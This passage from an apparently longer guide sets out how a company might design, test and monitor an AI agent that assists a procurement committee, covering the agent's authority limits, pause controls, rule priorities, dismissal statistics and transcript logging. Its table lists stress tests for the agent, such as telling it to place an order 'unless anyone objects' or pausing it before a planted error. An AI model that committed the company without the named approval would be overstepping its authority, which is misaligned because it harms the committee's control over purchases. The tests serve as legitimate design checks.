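| A member asks a question in private | The same answer anyone else would get. Facts about suppliers also go on the shared list, without the member's name | Explanations of terms stay private, and the agent won't argue one side | Nobody | Instructions, with code to publish the list daily and before a vote | Have Ruth and Joy ask the same thing |
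| A member asks for a recommendation | A reply that the whole committee has to request one | Gives one after a majority votes for it, members have recorded private ballots and the committee has agreed how much each criterion counts | A majority | Instructions, with code to record the vote | Have Ruth insist five minutes before the deadline |
| Members seem to settle something | An entry marked "proposed" | Marks it "decided" after a vote on the exact wording | A majority, by amending it | Code | Have members discuss a proposal and then change the subject |
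| Somebody wants the agent to contact a supplier or place an order | A request for approval that names the supplier, the action and any amount | None | The person the committee has authorised to approve it | Code that withholds access | Tell it to order "unless anyone objects" |
| Any member pauses the agent | It stops its unprompted messages | It still answers questions and reports failed conditions | The member who paused it, or a majority in a private ballot | A setting, with code to block the messages | Pause it just before a planted error |

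Code should also add the AI label and the link to the agent's instructions to every message. It should reject unprompted posts longer than 25 words and discard a drafted message if someone else posts first. Members' settings determine the threshold for making optional offers.

Marek can still use the pause to keep his wrong price from being corrected. To prevent this, the agent can keep updating a list of mismatched figures in the pinned document during a pause, and the voting form can show that list above the ballot. Marek can then stop the agent from posting in the channel, but he can't hide the right price from people about to vote. The company has to add to the role statement that these updates and notices about failed conditions continue during a pause. Otherwise, members who pause the agent would reasonably think it had broken its promise.

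### When two rules conflict

OpenClaw's two lists show why the company has to write down an order of priority. If it doesn't, the model decides which rule wins, and may decide differently next time. The committee's agent could follow this order, with each item giving way to those above it:

1. *Limits on its authority*: it doesn't vote, commit the company without approval or reveal what members tell it in private, except for supplier facts it adds to the shared list.
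2. *Published conditions*: it reports an apparent failure even if somebody has paused it.
3. *The committee's decisions*: these include the deadline Ruth sets as chair and any member's pause.
4. *Corrections and direct questions*: it corrects listed figures and answers factual questions.
5. *Quiet*: if nothing above calls for a message, it stays silent.
6. *Help with the discussion*: it sends the scheduled request, invitations and summary, and makes offers, only when they don't interrupt.

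Equal treatment isn't on the list because it applies to every item.

#### A safety-relevant error against silence

Suppose Joy has paused the agent so she can concentrate. Tom then writes that all three suppliers are certified for contact with food, but the agent has Birch's certificate, which expired in June. The threshold for speaking was 5/15, or about 33%, for an ordinary price correction. If the committee would lose 500 points by missing a real safety problem, the threshold falls to 5/505, or about 1%.

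If a 1% chance of a problem were enough, an agent could justify raising an alarm about almost anything, and members would soon ignore it. The rule therefore covers only conditions the company has published, and it requires a document suggesting that one of them hasn't been met. The agent posts, "Birch's food-contact certificate expired in June. Does anyone have a newer one?" It then stays quiet, because the rule allows it only one notice.

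The agent can wait three turns before posting to see whether Ines mentions the certificate first, because the first boxes won't arrive for weeks. If Ruth is about to call the vote, the agent should post straight away. An agent watching a conversation between people operating a machine would need a different rule, because three turns could be too late.

#### Inviting everyone against keeping pace

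On Friday at two o'clock, Ruth says the committee will vote at three. Joy declined the agent's invitation on Thursday, and Tom has been away and missed his. Another public request for opinions would slow down three people who are ready to vote and draw attention to Joy.

The agent can still send Tom the private invitation, since that takes up nobody else's time. When Ruth opens the vote, it can also state the count: "Three members have given a view in the channel and two haven't." It doesn't ask her to wait. If the committee regularly has to choose between hearing from everyone and finishing on time, the company should schedule the invitations earlier.

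#### A member's request against the group's decision

On Wednesday, the committee voted to drop Calder, one of three suppliers. On Thursday, Ines asks the agent in the channel to compare all three suppliers' delivery times. The agent should give her the figures in a thread, because the vote didn't bar anyone from looking up facts about Calder. It should also tell her that the committee dropped Calder and that she can propose bringing it back. The summary should list Calder as dropped unless the members vote to restore it.

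Even if four of the five committee members each privately ask the agent to rank the suppliers, the committee still has to vote for a recommendation, because none of the four knows the others have asked and the fifth has had no chance to object.

### Checking the agent after launch

Tests before launch use old discussions or people acting them out. Once the agent is in real committees, the company can also look at how members respond to it, but every response has more than one possible explanation.

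| Signal | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A member dismisses a message | It was unwelcome | The member has read it and wants it out of the way |
| A member pauses or mutes the agent | It speaks too much | The member needs to concentrate, or wants to stop a correction |
| Nobody replies to a message | Nobody needed it | It settled the matter |
| Few people remove the agent | They are satisfied | Removing it would also remove something they need |

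If members can dismiss a message with either a "Done" or a "Not useful" button, the company doesn't have to guess what a dismissal means. For corrections, it can check whether the next person to mention the price uses the right figure. If Tom writes "46,000" after the correction, the message worked even though nobody replied to it.

A short survey after the vote can include questions about whether the agent posted anything members would rather not have seen, and whether they ever wanted it to speak when it didn't. The second question matters because members can use a dismissal button only on messages the agent sent. As the Lisa study suggested, the survey won't reliably show whether the agent influenced the vote.

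#### A rise in dismissals

Suppose the company runs its agent in many committees. Before an update, members marked 12 of 150 messages as not useful, or 8%. Afterwards, they mark 27 of 150, or 18%. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 150 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 150) ≈ 0.038.

The increase is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 17.5 points. If the messages are independent, the increase is unlikely to be chance, but the update could have raised the rate of dismissals only slightly or roughly tripled it.

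Messages in the same committee aren't independent, because one irritated member may dismiss all of them. Suppose each set of 150 came from 30 committees, with five messages per committee, and the correlation between dismissals in the same committee is 0.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 1.34. The interval widens to roughly −0.1 to 20.1 points, which just includes zero.

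The mix of messages may also have changed. Suppose members dismiss 20% of invitations and 5% of corrections, both before and after the update. If the agent first sent 30 invitations and 120 corrections, they would dismiss 6 of each, or 12 in all. If it now sends 130 invitations and 20 corrections, they would dismiss 26 invitations and 1 correction, or 27 in all. Members are no more likely to dismiss either type, but the agent sends far more of the type they dismiss most often. The company would have to limit the number of invitations, and rewriting them might not help.

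It should also count dismissals per discussion. An agent that doubles its messages and keeps the same dismissal rate annoys people twice as often.

The company can act before it knows the cause. It can have the agent reply only when mentioned while somebody reads the 27 messages, or go back to the earlier version if the product allows it. It should be slower to conclude that the update was harmful, especially if it checks often. If it runs a comparison every week, it will see two or three apparently significant differences a year by chance, even if the agent never changes.

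#### Why silence from users is weak evidence

Many people who dislike an agent never say so, often out of politeness, as in the Lisa study. Employees also have to consider what their director will think if they complain about a tool the company chose.

A simple calculation shows how little silence tells the company. Suppose 30% of members find the agent annoying, one in ten of those complains, and one in a hundred of the other members does too. Among the people who don't complain, the share who find the agent annoying is

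(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 28%.

Hearing nothing from a member lowers the chance that they are annoyed from 30% to 28%. Even if all five members of a committee were annoyed, and each decided independently whether to complain, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did.

A product's design can make users' silence harder to interpret. Claude Tag stops replying unprompted in a channel where it keeps finding nothing to add, so members would then have no new unprompted messages to dismiss, whether or not they liked the earlier ones. In Teams, people may keep Facilitator just for the notes.

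Members complain even less often about missed interventions. If the agent fails to correct Arden's price and nobody opens the quote, the members have no reason to think anything went wrong.

#### Reading a sample

The company therefore needs somebody to read a random sample of discussions, including points where the agent stayed silent. The sample has to be large, because if a reviewer checks 100 silent turns and finds no missed interventions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Over 380 silent turns, that would be 11 missed interventions. Software can check for wrong prices by searching every discussion for figures that don't match the documents, which leaves the reviewer more time for summaries and invitations.

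*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a lawyer at Anthropic who uses Claude to check marketing material. Every Friday, Claude reviews that week's feedback from the lawyers and proposes changes to its instructions, and she approves or rejects each change. The committee's agent could have a similar review, but the person who approves the changes should have no stake in the choice of supplier. The changes should also wait until after the vote. Otherwise, whoever gives the most feedback could change the rules while the committee is still deciding.

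### Retesting after a change

An agent's model can change without anyone at the company changing its settings. In Claude Tag, an administrator can select a family of models instead of a specific one, and Anthropic says the channel then moves to a newer model in that family when the organisation gets access to it. Members can also ask Claude to switch models in a thread. Each reply names the model that produced it, so the company can at least see that the model has changed.

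Whether an agent stays silent also depends on the software around the model. OpenClaw's agents used to stay silent by answering with a code word. The software no longer treats that word as a request for silence, so OpenClaw tells owners to replace it with a new one in their instructions. If an owner missed this, the agent could still decide to stay silent but send a message anyway.

The company should choose a specific model where the product allows it, and keep a fixed set of transcripts to rerun whenever the model, software or instructions change. The reruns should include swap tests, a live replay to check timing, and each test in the specification. Tests of whether the agent influences votes need hundreds of groups, so the company can't repeat them for every update.

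If the provider changes the model without warning, the company can set the agent to reply only when mentioned until it passes its tests. The committee would lose the agent's price corrections during that time, but scheduled messages could go out from a template and the voting form could still flag mismatched figures. The company should compare the figures in separate software, since a check inside the agent might fail along with it.

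### What logging costs the members

All of this monitoring requires records of what people wrote. A reviewer needs the agent's posts and some context to find unwanted messages, but has to read conversations solely between colleagues to find places where the agent should have posted and didn't.

Setting an agent to reply only when mentioned doesn't stop it from collecting the group's other messages. By default, OpenClaw stores the group messages it skips so that the agent has context when somebody mentions it. Members may assume that a silent agent isn't reading their messages.

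A log can also reveal who asks for help. Administrators of Claude Tag can see everything Claude has done and who requested each task. If the committee's agent kept a similar log, Joy might stop asking what terms mean, and the company could mistake the drop in recorded questions for an improvement.

For routine monitoring, the company can record the type of each message the agent sends, the rule that triggered it, the model version and whether somebody dismissed it, but it doesn't need to record who dismissed it. In a committee of five, even anonymous counts may identify someone, so the company should combine results from several committees before anyone looks at them. It should also keep the results out of appraisals, partly because using them there could bring the agent under the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

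Full transcripts are more sensitive. The company could keep them for a fixed period after the vote, say 30 days, and let a reviewer read only the sampled discussions. It should tell members this before they start, and get their agreement before adding their discussion to its permanent test set. But deleting the transcripts destroys evidence. If Marek complains three months later that the summary left out his best argument, nobody can compare it with what he wrote. The company could let any member ask it to keep the transcript for longer, but the other four would then have their messages on file because of a dispute they may not be part of.
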